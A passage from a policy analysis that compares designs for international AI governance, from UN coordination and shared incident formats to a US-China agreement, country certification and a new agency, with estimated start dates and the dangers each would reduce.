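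The merger of the UN's rival cyber security processes is a better model for the UN Dialogue than for WAICO or Pax Silica. If the United States or Russia proposed a rival UN process on AI, the General Assembly could probably combine it with the Dialogue eventually. The cyber merger took seven years and produced a forum for discussion.

### How the designs compare

The dates in this table are estimates based on the two powers keeping their present policies, except where a design requires one of them to change.

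| Design | Would the powers prefer it to their own platforms? | Earliest likely start | Main danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided tasks, with the UN coordinating | China might, if WAICO gained a recognised role; the United States would not | Mapping now; a UN role after the Compact review | Gaps and contradictions between rules |
| Common incident format and shared tests | They could keep their platforms and do this as well | Format in 2027; shared tests some years later | Accidents and undetected flaws |
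| Narrow US-China agreement, later opened | Probably, for the few subjects it covers | 2027 | Misuse, and misread incidents in a crisis |
| Certification of countries | No; each would rather certify its own partners | About 2029, if several large markets begin | Unsafe civilian models from poorly regulated countries |
| One new agency | No | After 2030 | Potentially all civilian dangers |

The designs that could start soonest reduce fewer dangers because they require less of the two powers. A narrow agreement and a common incident format would work well together. Washington and Beijing will have to decide what to send through their incident channel, and a short form would list it. If the form used the safety institutes' definitions, other governments could adopt it without joining the agreement.

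Certification and a new agency both depend on a change in American policy that no design can bring about. In the forum game, even a venue both powers like is useless if each doubts that the other will come, and an agency would take years to build before either power could find out whether the other would take part. The EU could test part of the certification idea sooner by relaxing its checks on models from countries whose regulators show that their oversight matches its own. Developers might withhold their best models from Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the EU would need other large markets to act with it.
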